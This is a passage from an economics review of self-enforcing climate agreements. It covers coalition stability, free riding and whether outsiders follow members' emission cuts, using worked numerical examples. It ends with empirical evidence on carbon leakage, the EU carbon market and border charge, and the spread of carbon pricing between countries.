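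Diamantoudi and colleagues explain the paradox by noting that the smallest stable coalition is close to the critical size, where members behave almost as they would on their own. A stable coalition therefore can't change much, however large it is. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis had already noticed one effect of this in 2006, which is that members' welfare is almost at its lowest when the coalition is stable. In the example with steeply rising harm, each of the six members gains 0.7. A coalition of four or seven would give its members 4.5 each, but neither would be stable.

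Some of the large coalitions in this literature also require negative emissions, which are impossible. Barrett's simulations gave stable coalitions of anywhere from two countries to all of them, depending on the parameters, but did not stop emissions from falling below zero. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis chose parameters that keep every country's emissions positive, and so arrived at their limit of four members. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* puts the limit for the basic model at three.

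Rubio and Ulph (2006), in *Self-enforcing international environmental agreements revisited*, instead treated zero output as a floor that countries might reach. Larger coalitions can then be stable again, as in the example with steeply rising harm. Without a floor, that example's formulas would give a coalition of seven negative output, although the stable coalition of six still produces slightly more than zero. The limit of four members is therefore a result about moderate harm, not a general limit on treaty size.

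Whether moving first could rescue a climate agreement depends on which of these cases resembles the real world. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, in *Climate coalitions cannot avert the crisis only by moving first*, separate the cost of clean-up from the harm that emissions do. Cheap clean-up makes outsiders more responsive and allows large coalitions, but countries would then clean up even without an agreement. If clean-up is expensive, a large coalition forms only when harm is very severe, and it would again have to push net emissions below zero. They argue that the world currently combines severe harm with expensive clean-up, so moving first will not be enough, and they suggest adding technology transfers and links with trade agreements.

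All of these models treat countries as identical. Grabisch and colleagues report that a 2013 paper by Pavlova and de Zeeuw let both the value of emissions and the harm from them differ between countries. Large coalitions were stable only if they included countries that valued their emissions highly and suffered little harm, and those countries contributed little to the common effort. A treaty may therefore have many signatories mainly because it requires little of them, and it may achieve little as a result.

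## Agreements when outsiders follow the members' cuts

The coalitions in the previous section stay small partly because outsiders expand when members cut. Economists who study mergers have compared that case with the opposite one, where outsiders cut too. A merger resembles a partial agreement because the merging firms stop competing with each other, while other firms in the industry remain free to respond as they choose.

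*Losses From Horizontal Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1983) showed that when firms compete by choosing how much to sell, a merger can lower the joint profit of the firms that merge. Suppose three firms sell the same product, have no costs, and face a price equal to 100 minus total sales. Each sells 25 units at a price of 25 and earns 625. If two merged and the third kept selling 25 units, the pair would cut its combined sales from 50 to 37.5, and its joint profit would rise from 1,250 to about 1,406. But the third firm responds by expanding to 33.3 units, which leaves the pair with a profit of 1,111, less than before the merger. With ten such firms, a merger is profitable only if at least nine join.

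The result changes when firms sell similar but not identical products and compete on price. *Mergers under Entry* (Pesendorfer, 2005) summarizes a 1985 paper by Deneckere and Davidson as finding that mergers are then profitable regardless of the number of firms. Suppose each of three firms sells 60 units, minus four times its own price, plus the prices of the other two. Each charges 10 and earns 400. If two merge, they raise their prices to 11.74, and the third firm follows with a smaller increase, to 10.43. The merged firms then earn 413 each, compared with 408 if the third firm had kept its price at 10.

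The third firm earns 436, more than either merged firm, because it benefits from their higher prices while raising its own by less. Reitzes and Levy (1990), in *Mergers and Free Riders in Spatial Markets*, report that Deneckere and Davidson found the same result for every outside firm. The third firm also sells slightly more than before (41.7 units instead of 40), so it follows the others in raising its price but not in cutting its quantity. Whether an outsider follows an agreement can therefore depend on what the agreement restricts.

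In Reitzes and Levy's own model, free riding matters less because firms sit around a circle and each competes only with its two neighbours. If two neighbours merge, they earn more than every outsider except the firms next to them. The effects of restraint fade with distance in this model, which isn't true of greenhouse gases. Reitzes and Levy also point out that a coalition can disband at any time, while a merged firm can split up only by selling assets. A treaty is closer to a coalition, so it has to survive each member's temptation to leave.

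### How small responses add up

Suppose five outsiders each change their output by 0.05 units, in the same direction, for every unit change in everyone else's. If members cut 10 units, each outsider first cuts 0.5, or 2.5 in all. Each then cuts another 0.1 in response to the 2 units cut by the other four outsiders. The rounds keep shrinking, and the outsiders' cuts across all rounds total about 3.1 units. Total output falls by about 13.1 units, and the leakage rate is about −31%.

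For m outsiders with slope r, the further cut per unit cut by members is

m·r / (1 − (m − 1)·r).

If the slope were −0.05 instead, the same formula would give leakage of 21%. The size of the response differs between the two cases because outsiders that expand discourage one another from expanding, while outsiders that cut encourage one another to cut. With a slope of +0.05 and ten outsiders, the further cut is 91% of the members' cut. With twenty outsiders it is twenty times the members' cut, and with twenty-one the successive rounds of cuts never get smaller. These last two results show that a model with upward slopes needs a limit on how steep they are, and they should not be read as forecasts. *Climate Agreements in a Mitigation-Adaptation Game* (Bayramoglu, Finus and Jacques, 2016) imposes such a limit.

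That limit turns out to matter a great deal, because a coalition's members respond to one another as well. An example with clean-up shows this. Ten identical countries each value the first unit of total clean-up at 1, and each further unit is worth k more than the one before. Cleaning up x units costs a country x²/2. Let v be the value of one more unit at the total the countries end up with. An outsider cleans up v units, while each of s members cleans up s·v, because it counts the benefit to all s. Total clean-up is therefore (s² + 10 − s)·v, and since v equals 1 plus k times that total,

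v = 1 / (1 − k·(s² + 10 − s)).

With all ten countries in the agreement, the formula no longer holds once k reaches 0.01. Below that level, an outsider's slope is at most about 0.01, a fifth of the slope in the five-outsider example. Even with k at 0.0096, the seven outsiders facing a coalition of three add only 7% to the members' cuts. So in this kind of model with identical countries, outsiders follow the members only slightly. Outsiders would have to differ from members to match them more strongly.

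### What leaving costs

Even a small slope can change whether a country leaves, as the table shows for the same ten countries. Without an agreement, each would get a payoff between 9.5 and 11.

| Rise in value per unit of clean-up (k) | Total clean-up, all ten in | Payoff per member | Total clean-up after one leaves | Payoff of the country that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 82 | 81.5 |
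| 0.005 | 200 | 100 | 139 | 186 |
| 0.0096 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 385 | 1,087 |

In the first two rows, a country does better by leaving. In the last row, its departure makes clean-up less valuable to the other nine, and each cuts its clean-up from 250 units to 42. The country that leaves saves nearly all of its own clean-up cost, but loses more than that because the others clean up less. In the earlier example with a downward slope, the nine remaining members offset 60% of what a leaver added to total output, so the leaver lost much less.

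Full membership is stable here only if k is at least 0.0095, and k must also stay below 0.01. This narrow range helps to explain why full agreement was rare in one set of simulations by Bayramoglu and colleagues. With ten countries, all with upward slopes, 2,616 of the 2,620 cases produced a coalition of three, and the other four produced an agreement of all ten.

A coalition of three is also stable when k is 0.0096. Each member gets 14.3 and each outsider 19.9, and an outsider that joined would get only 18.8. Outsiders do better than members for the same reason as in the pricing example. Bayramoglu and colleagues prove that outsiders do better under every partial coalition when all countries choose at once, whichever way the reaction functions slope, because everyone enjoys the same total clean-up and members pay for more of it.

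The countries can't easily get from three members to ten by adding one at a time. In a coalition of nine, each member gets 204 and could get 332 by leaving. The tenth country would join, but the nine wouldn't stay long enough for it to do so. The countries would all have to join at once, each expecting the others to do the same.

Bayramoglu and colleagues conclude that a flatter downward slope doesn't always help an agreement. In another set of their simulations, reaction functions still sloped down, but less steeply than in the same model without adaptation, and some of the stable coalitions were smaller.

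### Adaptation to climate change

The example assumed that further clean-up becomes more valuable as the total grows. This holds when damage is concave in emissions, the condition mentioned at the start. Heugues shows that the countries may then have several equilibria without any treaty, some with high emissions and some with low. Every country is best off in the equilibrium with the lowest emissions, and once there, none would gain by emitting more on its own. Heugues suggests that a first step for cooperation could be to settle on that equilibrium. This is easier than holding together a treaty whose members all want to leave.

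Adaptation, such as building dykes or installing air conditioning, can make a country behave as if damage from climate change were concave, even though the physical damage may well not be. Ebert and Welsch showed this for two countries in papers from 2011 and 2012, and Bayramoglu and colleagues extended the analysis to treaties among many countries.

When other countries cut emissions, the climate problem shrinks, which makes a country's own next unit of cuts less valuable. But the country also needs less adaptation. With lower dykes, for example, it is more exposed to the remaining warming, which makes its own cuts more valuable. The reaction function slopes up if the second effect is larger.

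Some numbers show how the two effects combine. Suppose one more unit of clean-up abroad directly lowers the value of the country's own next unit by 0.0104. The country responds by doing 0.2 units less adaptation. If each unit of adaptation had been lowering the value of clean-up by 0.1, that value now rises by 0.02. The net effect is +0.0096, as in the last row of the table. If the cost of further adaptation rose four times as steeply, the country would adjust its adaptation by only 0.05 units, the net effect would be −0.0054, and the reaction function would slope down. In general, the condition is

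f² / j > g,

where g is the direct effect, f is how much a unit of adaptation changes the value of clean-up, and j is how quickly the cost of further adaptation rises (assuming, as here, that its benefits don't diminish).

Because f is squared, the slope depends on how strongly adaptation and clean-up affect each other, but not on the sign of the effect. If adaptation made clean-up more valuable instead of less, the country would respond to others' clean-up by adapting more, and this too would raise the value of its own clean-up.

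The timing of adaptation can also change the predictions for clean-up and treaty size. These models assume that countries choose adaptation at the same time as emissions or afterwards. But a dyke can last for decades, and a government that builds one early has less reason to clean up later. Rubio's (2018) review, *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements: Adaptation and Complementarity*, describes a two-country model in which early adaptation lowers total clean-up. It also cites a numerical exercise by Breton and Sbragia in which choosing adaptation first reversed the low participation they had found when countries chose it last.

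### Large coalitions and small gains

Upward-sloping reaction functions also aren't enough to produce a large coalition. Rubio compared two models that both have them. In the first, adaptation reduces damage by a proportion, so it does more when emissions are high. This model can support wide participation, and in a numerical example participation was larger when the gains from full cooperation were larger. In the second, adaptation works by subtraction, and the coalition has only three members however large the gains are.

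The difference comes from how outsiders' advantage over members changes as a coalition grows. In the second model, the advantage grows at an increasing rate. In the first, it grows more slowly and starts to shrink before everyone has joined, which reduces the reward for staying out.

Rubio's first model also shows how adaptation can produce concave losses. With physical damage proportional to total emissions E, and the damage and cost parameters set to 1, a country that adapts as well as it can has a total cost of 2√E − 1, including remaining damage and adaptation. Cutting emissions from 100 to 75 saves it 2.7, while cutting them from 50 to 25 saves 4.1, so an equal cut is worth more when emissions are lower.

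Even when everyone joins, the agreement may not be worth much. Payoffs in the last row of the table rise from 11 to 1,250, but these figures leave out what the countries gain from adaptation when nobody cleans up. With the numbers used above, adaptation alone must be worth at least 62,500 to each country. Otherwise the countries would stop adapting before they reached 2,500 units of clean-up, and the mechanism that makes clean-up more valuable would stop too. The agreement therefore adds at most about 2% to what each country already has.

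Bayramoglu and colleagues similarly found that, in every simulation, adaptation raised total welfare but lowered the percentage gain from a treaty. In the few cases where all ten countries joined, the percentage gain was smaller than that from a much smaller coalition in the same model without adaptation. Adaptation also lowered total clean-up on average, even in runs where reaction functions sloped upward, because large coalitions were rare.

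Finus and colleagues conclude that the paradox of cooperation persists when outsiders follow the members' cuts, with one exception. If clean-up makes adaptation more useful, countries adapt more as they clean up more. Adaptation then no longer needs to have prevented most of the damage already, so a treaty can add a great deal.

Furini and Bosello (2020) make a plausible case for that exception in *Accounting for adaptation and its effectiveness in International Environmental Agreements*. They argue that adaptation works better when damage stays manageable. For example, dykes fail in extreme floods, and fire services cope better with a few fires than with many. If this effect is strong enough, clean-up and adaptation support each other, and an agreement of all countries brings large gains. However, the same effect makes upward slopes less likely than in Bayramoglu and colleagues' model, because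 clean-up now helps other countries twice. It reduces damage and makes their adaptation work better, so they gain more from free riding. Where slopes do turn upward, Furini and Bosello again find that either three countries join or all of them do.

Finus and colleagues doubt that clean-up and adaptation support each other in practice. After an extensive search, they found only one study that claimed such a relationship, on flood prevention along the Brahmaputra and the Ganges. But most empirical work on adaptation hadn't looked for one, so the lack of studies is only weak evidence against it. Reaction functions can also slope up without this relationship.

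Rubio's first model is harder to fit into their conclusion. Countries in it adapt less when emissions fall, which is the ordinary case, yet participation rises with the gains from cooperation. Finus and colleagues derived their coalition sizes from a quadratic payoff function, while Rubio used a different one. The paradox may therefore depend on the shape of the functions as well as on how clean-up and adaptation interact. Nobody has measured these shapes well enough to say which model is more accurate.

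### Moving first

Members that move first cut less when outsiders offset part of the cut, but more when outsiders follow, because each unit they cut then leads outsiders to cut a little more too. Finus and colleagues prove that, for a coalition of a given size, these larger cuts increase the total reduction and make every country better off.

Outsiders gain the most when members move first. In the example with k at 0.0096, three members that move first clean up 3.83 units each instead of 3.54. Their payoffs rise by 0.04, and the outsiders' payoffs rise by 1.07. Moving first therefore makes staying out more attractive, which reverses the earlier result that it helps hold a coalition together.

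Finus and colleagues couldn't prove in general that the stable coalition is smaller when members lead. For their quadratic payoff function, an agreement of all countries needs a steeper slope when members lead than when all countries move simultaneously. In the ten-country example, the minimum value of k rises only from 0.00951 to 0.00956. If outsiders follow, a coalition has good reason to act early to improve the total, but it shouldn't expect more members to join as a result.

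### Trade and rising income

International trade can also lead outsiders to cut emissions, even without adaptation. Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, divide a country's response to cuts elsewhere into three effects.

- *Free riding* is the policy response described earlier, which raises the country's emissions.
- The *substitution effect* comes from prices. When members make less steel, for example, its price rises. Producers elsewhere want to make more, which raises emissions. Consumers find a clean environment cheap compared with steel and want more of it, which lowers emissions. The producers' side is stronger in any country that makes the dirty good.
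- The *income effect* depends on what the country sells. An exporter of dirty goods gets richer when their price rises, and richer people want a cleaner environment, so its government tightens the rules. An importer gets poorer and may loosen them.

If the income effect outweighs the other two effects, an exporter of dirty goods cuts its emissions when members cut theirs. This cannot happen in the model without trade, because only the free-riding effect is present.

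How strong the income effect must be depends on what else the country produces. A country that makes only dirty goods, and for which each unit of world emissions does the same harm, follows the members' cuts if a 1% rise in income raises the amount it would pay to avoid a unit of emissions by more than 1%. A country that also makes clean goods can shift workers into the dirty industry, so the effect must be much stronger. Suppose such a country's net exports of dirty goods equal 20% of its income, it spends 30% of its income on dirty goods, and a 1% rise in the price of dirty goods makes the right to emit worth 1.2% more to producers. Under Copeland and Taylor's condition, a 1% rise in income would then have to raise the amount it would pay by more than 4.5%, which seems high.

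The effect also depends on which countries cut. If rich countries import dirty goods and poor countries export them, a cut by the rich countries raises incomes in the poor ones and may lead to further cuts there. A cut by the poor countries would lower incomes in the rich ones, whose governments might then allow more emissions. Copeland and Taylor see this as a reason for rich countries to cut first.

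They add that developing countries' incomes may grow a great deal over the long periods that climate policy covers, and they cite evidence that richer countries accepted larger cuts under the Kyoto Protocol, which supports a link between income and climate policy. But most of that growth would happen whether or not the members cut emissions, and the reaction function should include only the part that their cuts cause. The model also has no separate market for fuel, so it leaves out the income that an oil exporter would lose when members burn less oil. Through the income effect, that loss would push the exporter's emissions up.

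### Technology that spreads

If members develop cheaper ways to cut emissions and outsiders can use them, outsiders may cut more even though they still want to free ride. Tokovenko and Koo (2011), in *The Effects of Unilateral Reduction of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, describe a 2004 model by Golombek and Hoel in which research is part of environmental policy and its results spread between two countries. Greater concern for the environment in one country can then lower emissions in both. In Gerlagh and Kuik's 2014 simulation model of the world economy, moderate spillovers could likewise make leakage negative.

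An example with one outsider shows how large the spillover must be to offset leakage. Suppose the outsider's next unit of clean-up is worth 20 minus a tenth of everyone's total clean-up, and costs twice the number of units it already cleans up. When members clean up 50 units, the outsider cleans up 7.1. When members increase to 60, the outsider drops to 6.7, which is leakage of about 5%. If the members' extra effort also lowers the outsider's costs by 7%, the two effects cancel and it stays at 7.1. If its costs fall by 10%, it cleans up 7.4 units and the leakage rate is about −2%.

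The more outsiders respond to members' cuts by free riding, the larger the fall in costs must be. As with income growth, the fall counts only to the extent that the members' cuts cause it.

Spillovers can help even if outsiders' emissions still rise. Tokovenko and Koo consider a country that taxes emissions and loses some production to a competitor abroad. If the country makes 100 goods with one unit of emissions each, and the tax reduces its production by 10% and its emissions per good by 5%, its emissions fall by 14.5 units. If the lost production all moves abroad, world emissions fall as long as the foreign plants emit less than 1.45 units per good. Technology that brings foreign plants closer to the home standard makes this more likely. Tokovenko and Koo still thought that a cut by one country alone was unlikely to reduce total emissions.

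Cheap technology gives outsiders little reason to join, though, because those that can copy it get the lower costs without joining. Members could keep the technology to themselves to encourage outsiders to join, but they would then lose the extra clean-up that outsiders would do with it.

### Norms

People who hope that others will follow a good example often have a norm in mind. A government may feel ashamed to pollute more than other countries do, or voters may punish it for doing so. If members cut their pollution, the average falls and an outsider looks worse by comparison, so one might expect it to cut too.

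*Shaping Climate Cooperation* (Diamantoudi, Hnatyshyn and Sartzetakis, 2025) models a norm under which a country loses welfare if it emits more than the world average and gains if it emits less. When all countries choose their emissions at the same time, the norm makes them all emit less than they otherwise would. But outsiders still raise their emissions when members cut, and by more than they would without the norm.

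This follows from the model's assumption that each further unit above the average adds less shame than the one before. When members cut, an outsider finds itself further above the average, where one more unit adds less shame, so it has less reason to hold back. If each further unit added more shame than the last, outsiders would respond less, and if the effect were strong enough, they would follow the members' cuts.

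In the earlier ten-party example with a coalition of three, leakage is 26% without a norm. If the penalty for one more unit above the average falls by 0.2 with each unit, leakage rises to 37%. If it rises by 0.2, leakage falls to 16%, and if it rises by 1, leakage is −17%. As with damage, the direction of the response depends on curvature, and it isn't obvious which curvature describes a government's reputation. A country far above the average may have stopped caring about criticism, or each further unit may draw more criticism than the last.

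Norms do little to increase membership in this model either. The stable coalition gets no larger when all countries choose at once, though it does grow when members choose first, partly because outsiders' stronger response gives members more influence over them. If members care more about the norm than outsiders do, the coalition shrinks in both versions. Diamantoudi, Hnatyshyn and Sartzetakis therefore recommend trying to persuade the countries outside the agreement, whose attitude matters more than the members'.

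Other models give moral motives a more direct role in joining. Diamantoudi, Hnatyshyn and Sartzetakis describe work by Eichner and Pethig in which a duty to take part enlarges coalitions, but a duty to emit less does not. In a model by van der Pol and colleagues, modest altruism in the decision to join can keep all countries in the agreement. When Schopf extended that altruism to the choice of emissions, coalitions never exceeded six members. So a motive for restraint doesn't necessarily lead countries to join, and they may have a motive to join that doesn't change how they respond from outside.

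These slopes are hard to measure. Finus and colleagues found no estimates in the large models that economists use to study climate policy, most of which don't let regions respond to one another strategically. Several statistical studies find that environmental standards in different countries or regions rise together. Finus and colleagues attribute this mainly to political pressure, shared technology and trade, since adaptation plays no part in those studies.

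## Measured leakage and imitation in climate policy

Economists know much more about leakage through markets and relocation than about how governments respond to one another. They estimate leakage either by simulating the world economy or by studying trade and company records after a policy has started. Researchers have also studied whether one country's carbon price or climate law leads other governments to introduce their own.

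### Simulations of the world economy

Most simulations use a computable general equilibrium model, which divides the world into regions that have their own industries and consumers and trade with each other. The modeller fits it to production and trade data, puts a carbon price on the members, and solves for the prices at which supply equals demand in every market. Outsiders' emissions change because the carbon price changes what they pay for fuel and goods. The modeller then calculates the leakage rate by comparing the result with a run that has no carbon price.

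Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, gathered 310 estimates from 25 studies from 2004 to 2012. Every study also simulated a *border carbon charge*, which makes importers pay for the carbon emitted in producing the goods they bring in.

| | Without a border charge | With a border charge |
|---|---|---|
| Mean leakage rate | 14% | 6% |
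| Typical range | 5% to 25% | −5% to 15% |
| Lowest and highest estimates | 2% and 41% | −41% and 27% |
| Change in members' heavy-industry output | −16% to −0.1% | −15.5% to +2.2% |
| Change in members' welfare | −1.58% to +0.02% | −0.9% to +0.40% |

The welfare figures leave out the benefits of a more stable climate.

All of these leakage rates are far below 100%, but *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) cites a 2005 simulation with leakage of up to 130%.

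The estimates may also agree more closely than they should. Fourteen of the 25 studies appeared in one special issue of a journal, and most of the models rely on the same trade database. Branger and Quirion add that modellers can compare their results with earlier ones and adjust their settings, which would bring the estimates closer together.

Leakage in these models comes mainly from lower fuel prices and the relocation of heavy industry. Relocation depends on how readily buyers switch between home and foreign products, and Branger and Quirion found higher leakage in models that assume buyers switch easily. They also found that leakage rises when members cut emissions more deeply, and falls when more countries join or when the policy covers all greenhouse gases instead of carbon dioxide alone. Their statistical model explains only about half of the variation between estimates.

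The coalition models also predict that leakage falls as membership grows, so this pattern could come from the responses of either markets or governments. The result about deeper cuts distinguishes the two, because the leakage rate in the quadratic model doesn't depend on the size of the cut.

A border charge lowered leakage in every pair of simulations that differed only in whether they included one. Other things being equal, it reduced the leakage rate by six percentage points. Much of the remaining leakage probably comes from lower fuel prices, which a border charge barely affects. The charge also shifts part of the cost of the policy onto outsiders, and world welfare fell in the few studies that reported it.

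### Trade under the Kyoto Protocol

Simulations of leakage depend on assumptions about how people and companies respond to prices. Aichele and Felbermayr instead examined what happened to trade when countries took on Kyoto targets. They estimated the carbon emitted in making traded goods, including emissions from earlier stages of the supply chain, for 40 countries and 12 industries in each year from 1995 to 2007.

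Aichele and Felbermayr then used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from their size and the cost of trading between them. Countries that accepted targets may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as how much their voters cared about the environment, so they included separate controls for each country in each year.

Having a Kyoto target raised the carbon emitted in making a country's imports from countries without targets by about 8%, and the carbon intensity of those imports by about 3%. Leakage was clear in at least five of the twelve industries, including basic metals and paper, but not in textiles or wood products.

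The leakage rate is measured against the country's own emissions cut, so an 8% rise in imported carbon does not by itself determine it. Suppose a country would otherwise have imported goods containing 20 units of carbon from outsiders. The rise adds 1.6 units. Leakage through this trade would be 16% if the country cut its own emissions by 10 units, and 40% if it cut them by 4.

The data also end a year before the Kyoto targets took effect in 2008. Any effect must therefore have come from policies that countries adopted in preparation, and Aichele and Felbermayr assume that countries with targets had stricter policies. Their estimate leaves out leakage through fuel prices, so it covers only part of total leakage.

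In a later presentation, Felbermayr (2018) compared 1995–2000 with 2004–2007 and used whether countries had joined the International Criminal Court to help isolate Kyoto's effect. Countries that join one treaty are more likely to join another, but joining the court shouldn't change a country's emissions. Kyoto lowered emissions within the borders of countries with targets but had no effect on their carbon footprints, which count emissions from everything a country consumes, wherever it was made.

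Taken literally, this would mean that imported carbon replaced the entire cut. That is a much stronger result than the simulations give, and I would be wary of treating it as a 100% leakage rate.

A footprint also includes imports from other countries with targets, and a small fall in footprints could easily go undetected in this kind of data.

### Companies in the EU's carbon market

The EU's Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, requires power stations and factories to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Studies of this market have mostly found no leakage.

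Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, found no evidence of leakage. They combined trade data with the carbon market's own records, tested four measures of the policy's burden on each industry, and looked at both an industry's net trade and its trade with individual countries. The cost of carbon varied enough between products for an effect to be visible. In *Has the European Emissions Trading System Induced Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, a preliminary version of the study, it ranged from 0.1% to 50% of the final price.

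Multinational companies should find it easiest to move emissions abroad, since they already have plants there. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2022) examined the regional emissions of 1,122 companies, 261 of which were subject to the EU carbon market. It found no shift of emissions out of Europe, even among energy-intensive companies or towards countries with lax climate policies. Research on German companies found much the same for investment. Nicolas Koch, one of the researchers, told Clean Energy Wire that the effect was particularly small in energy-intensive industries, where plants are expensive to move.

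These results may be due more to the policy's leniency than to companies' reluctance to move. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues conclude only that *modest* differences in carbon prices do not cause leakage. The EU also gave heavy industry most of its permits free to stop it from leaving. If companies stayed because they barely paid for their emissions, they might still leave once they have to pay in full.

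Small effects are also hard to detect. Suppose a company emits 100 units in Europe and 200 elsewhere, and the carbon market makes it cut 5 units in Europe. With leakage of 20%, its emissions elsewhere would rise by one unit, or 0.5%, which ordinary changes in demand could easily hide. A study that finds no displacement may therefore be consistent with the leakage rates in the simulations. Data on a company's own emissions also don't show sales lost to foreign rivals, although trade data should.

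Other studies do find leakage. Schroeder and Stracca, in *Carbon leakage and international cooperation*, used annual country-level data and found that carbon taxes cause leakage, particularly in countries that are more open to trade. They also cite a 2023 study by Böning and colleagues that found leakage from the EU carbon market. Taken together, the evidence makes very high leakage from the EU's early carbon prices unlikely, but it doesn't rule out some leakage.

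### The EU's border charge

The EU now plans to phase out free permits and rely on a border charge instead. This charge, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, initially covers iron and steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. From October 2023 importers only had to report the emissions from producing these goods. Since January 2026 those importing at least 50 tonnes a year have also had to pay for these emissions, according to ICAP, an international forum for governments with carbon markets.

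The first year of reporting had no visible effect on trade, according to the Centre for European Reform's *Learning from CBAM's transitional phase*, which isn't surprising because importers had to file paperwork but not pay anything. Foreign producers may still have started to prepare for the charge. *Cross-Border Carbon Pricing, Decarbonization, and Emissions Disclosure* (En and Raney, 2026) studied 2,664 firms in 12 countries outside the EU. It compared firms that had exported the covered products before the charge with firms in the same countries and industries that had not.

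The exporters' emissions per unit of revenue fell by about 9.8% more than those of the other firms. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. Higher prices can lower this measure by raising revenue, but En and Raney also found that the exporters' total emissions fell relative to those of the other firms. The response was stronger among firms with more EU customers, as one would expect if the charge caused it.

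Firms that already published their emissions responded more, as did those that were already relatively clean. This is probably because the importer pays according to a default value if an exporter can't document its emissions. A clean producer gains by proving that it does better than the default, while a dirty one may prefer to be judged by it. En and Raney warn that better measurement by firms that already published their emissions could explain part of the difference between the groups.

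Exporters can also send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, a practice known as *resource shuffling*. This lowers what importers pay without lowering emissions. Shuffling can't explain En and Raney's result, which covers all of a firm's emissions, but the Centre for European Reform expects it to limit the charge's effect in the first years.

So far the charge is small compared with Europe's trade. Dolphin and Ferrucci, in *The EU's CBAM*, estimate that it adds 0.1% to the value of EU imports, averaged across all goods. The effect on individual products can be much larger. The European Commission expected the charge to reduce imports of covered aluminium by 4% and fertiliser by 26% by 2030.

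A charge on steel alone also leaves out goods made from steel. A European manufacturer of steel parts pays more for its steel, while a foreign competitor can use cheaper steel and export the finished part to Europe without paying the charge. On 1 December 2026 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to extend the charge to 417 more products from 2028, mostly industrial goods with a high steel and aluminium content. This would raise the annual value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion, according to EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026).

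### Governments that copy

Major economies had fewer than 40 climate laws in 1997 and almost 500 by the end of 2013. *Do international factors influence the passage of climate change legislation?* (2015) examined laws in 66 jurisdictions and found that the passage of similar laws elsewhere strongly influenced whether a country passed its own. A related working paper, *Domestic dynamics and international influence* (2015), attributes this to peer pressure, learning or both. Countries also tended to pass more climate laws after hosting an international climate summit.

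Carbon pricing seems to spread in a similar way. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff found in *Global benefits of the international diffusion of carbon pricing policies* (2023) that when one country adopts a carbon price, the probability that a neighbour does so rises by several percentage points on average. *Leadership in carbon pricing encourages other countries to follow*, climatechange.ie's summary of the research, reports that countries appear to influence each other partly through international organizations, and that free riding does not seem to be the main response to a country that leads.

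*International spillovers and carbon pricing policies* (Dolphin and Pollitt, 2018) proposes two reasons for this spread. Early adopters develop and demonstrate cleaner technology, which makes a carbon price cheaper for others to introduce, and governments also respond directly to similar policies abroad. The first reason resembles the technology spillovers in the previous section, and the second is closer to following an example in the usual sense.

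A rise of a few percentage points in the chance that neighbours adopt a carbon price can outweigh market leakage when those neighbours emit far more than the first adopter. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a small country adopts a carbon price and cuts its emissions by 5 units. With market leakage of 14%, outsiders add 0.7 units. The country's neighbours together emit 1,000 units, each becomes 4 percentage points more likely to adopt a carbon price, and a carbon price lowers an adopter's emissions by 5%. Imitation would then cut their expected emissions by 2 units, so outsiders' expected emissions fall by 1.3 units and the leakage rate is −26%.

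If a large country with the same neighbours cuts 100 units, outsiders add 14 through markets and still remove only 2 through imitation, so leakage is 12%. Imitation therefore matters most for countries with small emissions of their own, as climatechange.ie also argues. In this example, neighbours respond to the existence of the carbon price, whatever the size of the cut. A country might attract as many imitators with a weak carbon price as with a strict one.

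Countries may also adopt similar policies at similar times without copying one another. Neighbours often have similar incomes and industries, and may face the same election issues or the same pressure from a trading partner. A study that leaves out one of these shared causes will attribute the later country's decision to the earlier country's example.

*Carbon pricing moves in clusters* (Climate Policy, 2019) describes groups of places that adopted carbon pricing at similar times. One group was in China, where a single central decision lay behind all the adoptions. Each of the other groups had its own mix of economic conditions, politics and international influence. *The paradox of climate policy diffusion*, by Savin, Mundt and Bellanca, points out that earlier studies disagree about how much international influence matters.

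The EU's border charge has given many countries a shared reason to adopt carbon prices. Importers can deduct any carbon price that the producer has paid at home. Suppose making a tonne of steel produces two tonnes of emissions and the EU carbon price is €80 per tonne. If the exporting country has no carbon price, the EU collects €160. If the exporting country charges €30 per tonne of emissions, it collects €60 and the EU collects €100. The total charge on steel sold to Europe is €160 in both cases, but in the second case €60 of it stays in the exporting country.

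Türkiye and Brazil have considered carbon pricing partly because of the EU's carbon charge on their exports, according to the Centre for European Reform. If they go ahead, a study of adoption dates might count them as following Europe's example, although they would be responding to the charge. *The Network Effects of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025) includes this incentive in a trade model by letting the charge change with carbon prices at home and abroad. An agreement without a similar charge is unlikely to produce the same response.

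### Why low leakage doesn't show that outsiders follow

Leakage studies mostly describe companies and markets, while the reaction functions in coalition models describe the choices of governments. Low measured leakage, even combined with the spread of carbon pricing, therefore does not establish that outsiders' reaction functions slope up.

Most simulations hold outsiders' climate policies fixed. Suppose members cut emissions by 100 units, and emissions elsewhere rise by 14 units because fuel prices fall and trade shifts. The simulation gives a leakage rate of 14% however outside governments change their policies. If those governments relax their rules and add another 20 units, the full leakage rate is 34%, and if they tighten their rules and remove 20 units, it is −6%.

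Comparisons between companies can also miss how governments respond. En and Raney compare exporters with other firms in the same country and industry. If a government relaxed its rules for the whole industry, both groups would emit more and the difference between them could stay the same. This comparison helps to isolate the effect of a border charge on companies, but it removes most of the policy response that the coalition models describe.

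A country's total emissions reflect its government's response, but also economic growth, fuel prices and everything else that affects them. Schroeder and Stracca note that emissions have fallen in many advanced economies since the early 2000s while rising in many developing ones, and that it is unclear how much of this is leakage.

Many outsiders also had little climate policy to relax when the Kyoto Protocol and the EU carbon market began. A government without a carbon price can't respond to members' cuts by lowering it. Its reaction function may look flat for that reason alone, and could start to slope down once the government has a policy to weaken.

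Studies of how carbon pricing spreads look at governments, but they record when a government first adopts a policy, not how strict the policy is afterwards. A country that introduces a carbon price after its neighbour does, then keeps the price low because other countries are cutting emissions, would count as a follower in these studies and as a free rider in the coalition models.

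## Laboratory experiments on responses to restraint
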